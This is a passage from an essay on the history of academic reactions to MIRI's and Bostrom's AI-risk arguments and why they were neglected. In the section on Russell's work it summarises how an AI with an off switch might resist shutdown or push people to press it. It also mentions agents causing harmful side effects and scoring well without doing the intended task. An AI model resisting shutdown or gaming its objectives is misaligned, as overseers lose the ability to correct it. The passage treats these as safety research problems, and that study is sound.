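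This is the closest thing from the period to a survey of researchers about the institute's image, though MIRI did not say how many people it asked. The researchers' answers support Muehlhauser's belief that a name could put researchers off. But they were talking about names that declare a position, and the announcement does not mention Kurzweil's forecasts or transhumanism. By the researchers' standard, "Center for AI Safety", a favourite among the LessWrong readers who had answered Muehlhauser, might also have been too narrow.

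## Comparison cases and later histories

Remarks about the institute's reputation can show that some people disliked its name or associates, but not that they would have listened otherwise. Comparing the institute with others who gave similar warnings provides slightly better evidence on that question. If ties to transhumanism caused the neglect, people with good credentials and no such ties should have received more attention.

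### Warnings from better-placed people

Weld and Etzioni (1994), computer scientists at the University of Washington, warned in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. In their example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. This is a small version of the institute's worry that an agent would do what its user said and cause harm the user never thought to forbid.

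They offered a partial solution, which they called a "dont-disturb" constraint. The user names a condition, such as "every file either still exists or has a copy on tape", and the agent must never make it false. Let $W_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ its state after the agent's $j$th action. A plan of $n$ actions is safe if, for each particular case $c$ of the condition (here, each file),

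$$c \text{ true in } W_0 \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ true in } W_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, n$$

The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. If its plan includes deleting an unsaved file, it can copy the file to tape first, or drop that step and look for another plan. Dont-disturb constraints override direct orders. Under a weaker kind, "restore", the agent only has to tidy up afterwards, and the user's goal takes priority.

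Weld and Etzioni assumed an agent with complete knowledge in a world that nothing else changes, and they did not discuss machines smarter than people. They wrote that their work raised more questions than it answered. AAAI published the paper in its 1994 conference proceedings, and the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation helped fund the research. So a modest version of the worry could reach a leading venue without trouble.

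The call seems to have had little effect. In 2009 the AAAI panel was still asking for methods to minimise unexpected outcomes. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a technical agenda of five problems. The first, as listed in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), is "negative side effects", and the deleted files are an example. This is indirect evidence of neglect, since researchers may have tried and failed in the intervening years, but transhumanism could hardly have caused any neglect there was.

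In 1995, five years before the institute was founded, Russell and Norvig asked students in their textbook what would happen if AI research succeeded. Near the end of the 932-page first edition, a short section called "What if we do succeed?" borrows a scene from a David Lodge novel, in which somebody dismays a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig thought the equivalent question would confuse AI researchers just as much. They didn't argue for a particular danger, so critics had little to dispute. The book became the standard text, yet in 2013 Russell was still asking his colleagues the same question under nearly the same title. By then the third edition discussed the danger of success at some length and cited Yudkowsky's chapter.

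Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had no university post when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were in one respect worse than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether.

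The response to Joy was quick and public. That month he debated Kurzweil and Moravec on a panel at Stanford. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, replied that he had left out the laws, institutions and habits that shape how people use technologies. Joy had some connection to Kurzweil's circle, since he said a conversation with Kurzweil had started him worrying, but people still answered him. Most of the argument was about whether to stop research, though, and his remedy included no research problem for AI researchers who carried on.

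Much earlier, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the essay. Within months, Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program, published a refutation in *Science*, arguing that a machine has no will of its own. Yudkowsky seldom got such a quick reply from a leading researcher, but Wiener's warning did not create a field of research either, despite his eminence.

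Steve Omohundro is a mixed case because he had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois but also had ties to the institute by the time he published his 2008 paper on AI drives. Russell and Norvig used his chess program in their third edition, Nilsson recommended an article of his, and Allen and Wallach wrote a response to him in *Singularity Hypotheses*. For one short paper, that is a better record than Yudkowsky had, even though Omohundro's ties to the institute were publicly known. His argument was easier to use than a treatise with its own vocabulary, and it started from economics that his readers already accepted.

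These people's standing evidently helped them get published and get replies, but it did not persuade many AI researchers to work on the problem. So even if transhumanism hurt the institute, dropping it would probably have won the institute little more than a politer hearing.

### *Superintelligence* and the 2016 conference

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) provides a second test, because Bostrom had closer formal ties to transhumanism than Yudkowsky did. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, along with Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years. The portrait is sympathetic, draws on interviews with both men and appears on Bostrom's website, but Ough had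 no obvious reason to exaggerate Bostrom's links to transhumanism.

Bostrom's book still became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. This suggests that transhumanism alone was not enough to keep an author from being heard.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom had a post at Oxford. Ough writes that their joint publications "symbolised" the entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Its staff did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. The institute closed in April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty.

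Few of the famous admirers of Bostrom's book were AI researchers, who as a group were much less enthusiastic. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) described Bostrom's talk at that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix as the most controversial in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the platform gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. Conitzer assumed that most people shrugged and went back to work.

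The objections at the talk were about evidence. Oren Etzioni, by then director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that the problem made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was like responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only about how someone might abuse it.

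Etzioni had co-written "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" in 1994, so he was not hostile to safety as a subject. That paper had no data about dangerous agents either, but it did have definitions and a planning method that another researcher could improve. Bostrom's talk gave Etzioni's colleagues nothing comparable to work with.

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, attributed AI researchers' coolness to their field's history. Early AI researchers had promised too much, and their reputation and funding collapsed twice. Their successors wanted to be rigorous and respected, so they chose narrow technical problems and avoided anything that looked like hype. Many in machine learning even stopped calling themselves AI researchers. An AI course spends perhaps one lecture on philosophy and then teaches students to write programs that play Connect Four. Researchers were also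 used to finding that each success, such as chess, depended on special tricks that did not carry over to other problems.

Conitzer never mentions transhumanism. He had a stake, since he held a Future of Life Institute grant funded by Musk's $10 million donation, and he thought that people who know AI could not be complacent. But his explanation would apply equally well to the years before 2014, because a profession that had worked so hard to look scientific had reason to avoid forecasts of superintelligence from anyone. He did note that Bostrom and Max Tegmark were outsiders to AI, so who made the forecasts may have mattered for that reason, rather than because of transhumanism.

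Even this reception was an improvement on 2009, when AAAI's panel reported its scepticism of the argument without naming anyone who had made it. In 2016 AAAI invited one of those people to speak, and its president answered him in public.

### Messenger, form or progress

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made much the same objections to three very different people. He reviewed *Superintelligence* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015 and explained his views further in *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that takes the risk seriously. He called the fears of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, Russell misdirected, and said all three thought that being smart enough lets you "be God". He argued that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019, however much the visitor knew. He also thought that it was fairly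 easy to design a machine that people can turn off, and that a machine with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paperclips.

Davis had worked for years on giving computers common sense, so he was inclined to see it as the missing piece. His last argument is open to the objection Muehlhauser had made to Hibbard, that a machine can understand what people want without having it as a goal. But Davis also believed that programmers could build in moral rules good enough to prevent anything "spectacularly foolish and evil". This separate claim is harder to dismiss. He put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within 200 years at under 1%. He gave similar answers to an Oxford philosopher, a Berkeley professor and a man without a degree, so he was evidently judging the argument rather than the credentials of the person making it.

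Russell was well placed to persuade other researchers because he had co-written their textbook and had no transhumanist past to explain. In 2014 he published a warning with Stephen Hawking and Tegmark, and in 2016 he founded a research centre at Berkeley on AI compatible with human interests. He also changed the form of the argument, so his prominence may not fully explain the change in reception.

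In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) summarise work by Nate Soares of MIRI and others on the problem of designing a machine with an off button. If the machine values being switched off too little, it resists shutdown, and if it values this too much, it tries to make people press the button. If the designers balance the two, the machine has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

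Russell's proposal was to make the machine unsure what people want. Let $U$ be the value to people of something it might do. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks first, and people allow the action only when $U$ is positive, it gets

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$$

which is never less than either. Suppose $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Acting is then worth 2 on average, but asking is worth 5, so the machine gains by leaving people in control. The result assumes that people judge correctly, and the advantage disappears once the machine is certain. Davis thought this approach "too clever by half". Still, it turned Omohundro's chess robot into a problem that an AI researcher could write a paper about.

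*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* went further in the same direction. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both argued with Yudkowsky at the October 2013 meeting. Besides side effects, the paper covered machines that score well without doing the intended task, supervision that people can practically provide, safe experimentation, and reliability when conditions change. Someone could work on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence. Steinhardt had recommended something like this to the institute in January 2014.

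AI advanced quickly over the same period. Burden and colleagues date the deep learning revolution to 2012, when large neural networks began to do well at recognising images, and later at playing Atari games and Go. Until then, the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled about every two years. Their chapter's estimates of the doubling time after that range from 3.4 to nearly 10 months. Conitzer wrote that the results impressed AI researchers partly because the same techniques kept working on different problems, and that most of the field had dismissed this line of research until it succeeded.

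The timing suggests that progress in AI did more than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to change researchers' attitudes. Russell's Beijing panel met in August 2013, after the first deep learning successes and a year before the book, so Bostrom can't have started the change alone. Shane Legg had told Kruel that the subject would stay fringe until researchers thought AGI might arrive in their lifetimes. But the typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey already expected human-level machines soon enough for many respondents to see them, and the subject had still remained fringe for most of the field. Working systems, which made odd failures easy to demonstrate, may have mattered more than forecasts.

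Some people remained unpersuaded as AI progressed. Davis said in 2019 that startling progress in machine understanding would shorten his timeline and make the problem harder. One of his tests was whether a program could read a story and answer questions about it, which language models now do routinely.

### The histories

Burden and colleagues describe a progression from "pure speculation" before 2000 to a rigorous discipline. The astronomer Martin Rees had put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Rapture. Burden and colleagues call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because nobody then had a formal framework or observations to support such claims. On this account, academics stayed away because the early case was weak.

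They were writing in a book Rees co-edited, an introduction to existential risk studies, and had an interest in presenting the field as respectable. They date the new rigour to the 2000s and credit Yudkowsky and Bostrom with much of it. That credit is generous, given what Muehlhauser conceded to Goertzel in 2012. They note that people do not obviously maximise a utility function, so the framework that made the work look rigorous may not describe every intelligent system. They suggest that publicity for *Superintelligence* may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

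The political scientists Fisher and Severini have no obvious stake in either side's success. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they trace belief in an AI-driven transformation to the Singularitarian movement. They find a forerunner in the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal output to that of human thought, which he expected to rise towards infinity by 2025. They argue that some later writers found Kurzweil's talk of destiny too mystical and stopped using the movement's language, but they doubt that these writers also gave up its assumptions, and use Bostrom's book as their example. If they are right, the change after 2013 was partly in vocabulary, which fits what the institute's own market research had found about names.

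Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* puts "mainstreaming" and "separation from transhumanism" in the same period, 2013 to 2022. Bostrom's ties to transhumanism make it doubtful that one caused the other, and the same years also brought far more money and far better machines.

Since then the tie to transhumanism has become a much more common criticism. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that it is central to understanding the race to build AGI. Their acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism (which seeks the most effective ways of doing good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Their paper traces the bundle's roots to eugenics. Its page on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, is titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* and addresses how AGI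 became a dominant goal in AI.

Gebru and Torres are therefore explaining the movement's influence and say little about neglect. In a later article, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates its enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. On that account, transhumanism helped attract wealthy people, regardless of what university researchers thought. Gebru works on the harms of existing AI systems, which compete with extinction for attention, and Torres once belonged to the movement they now criticise. On the other side, Brennan questioned in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative. That article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism.

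Other papers have taken up the criticism. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on Gebru and Torres to argue that the AI safety community's ties to eugenics make it hard to address anti-Blackness. This moral objection concerns whom the field intends to save. Hardly any academic is on record as giving it as a reason for ignoring the institute before 2014, so using it to explain that earlier silence would project a later dispute onto those years.

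Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, explain the field's growth without much reference to whether academics found the argument convincing. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave the community large sums, and the community survived the exchange's bankruptcy. Ahmed and colleagues are critical of the community and say that understanding its culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their work to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

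Their account suggests that supporters of the institute's ideas got around academic indifference by creating their own places to publish and work. Muehlhauser had considered this in 2011, when he listed reasons not to publish in journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* concludes that researchers who did this escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Conitzer's grant, by contrast, drew an established academic into the subject on terms he found manageable. He and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the money to study how AI could make ethical decisions.

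Recent academic summaries mostly treat the institute's founder, Yudkowsky, as an ordinary early figure in the field. *Mind the Gap!* calls Bostrom and Yudkowsky philosophers and begins the history of AI safety with them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as one of the field's intellectual roots, but says the field took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as people began to use AI systems in practice. Neither treats his lack of a degree as a problem.

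### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented the old argument to a general audience in its strongest form. The book's website prints praise from several professors. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" in 2009, called the book "essential reading". Scott Aaronson, who had once explained why he didn't spend his life worrying about the singularity, wanted everyone who cares about the future to debate its thesis. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price asked readers to say what the book gets wrong.

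Publishers print only favorable comments, and neither Selman nor Aaronson says in his that the thesis is true. Price had helped to found a Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Aaronson had spent time working on safety at OpenAI. Still, Yudkowsky had no degree in 2009 or in 2025, and his manner had not become noticeably milder, so Selman's willingness to recommend him is hard to explain by changes in his credentials or manner.

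Hostile reviewers revived several old complaints. In *The New York Times*, the novelist Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* brought up the Harry Potter fan fiction and scandals involving Yudkowsky's readers before calling the argument urgent but poorly developed. The science writer Adam Becker, who had published his own attack on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, found no evidence-based scientific case in the book, a criticism close to Etzioni's joke in Phoenix. Even Collier, who writes from inside the AI safety world, wrote in *More Was Possible* that the book was less coherent than the authors' earlier work.

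Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written a book with Davis, thought things were worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". This was consistent with his long-held view that current AI methods are inadequate. Kraus (2025) stated his conclusion in the title of his *Lawfare* review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Both reviewers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how strong the case is, an ordinary kind of disagreement that the institute found hard to get in the 2000s.

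The intelligence explosion, the least secure step in the argument in 2008, still attracts the most technical criticism. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews academic objections to it, which concern its growth assumptions, bottlenecks such as computing power, and the limits of self-improvement. It cites the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as part of that literature. It also lists critics of "charismatic extinction narratives", so complaints about how people argue for the danger have become a separate academic topic.

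Goertzel had wanted the institute to write down its strongest claim so that people could dispute its parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) did this for the new book, using the methods by which engineers argue that a system is safe. It interprets the book's thesis as saying that building superintelligence with current techniques causes catastrophe, and divides this into four parts that must all be true, the first being that current techniques can reach superintelligence at all. As with the claim Goertzel disputed, the probabilities of the parts multiply. Even if each part has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole thesis has only about a 66% chance, well short of the certainty in the book's title.
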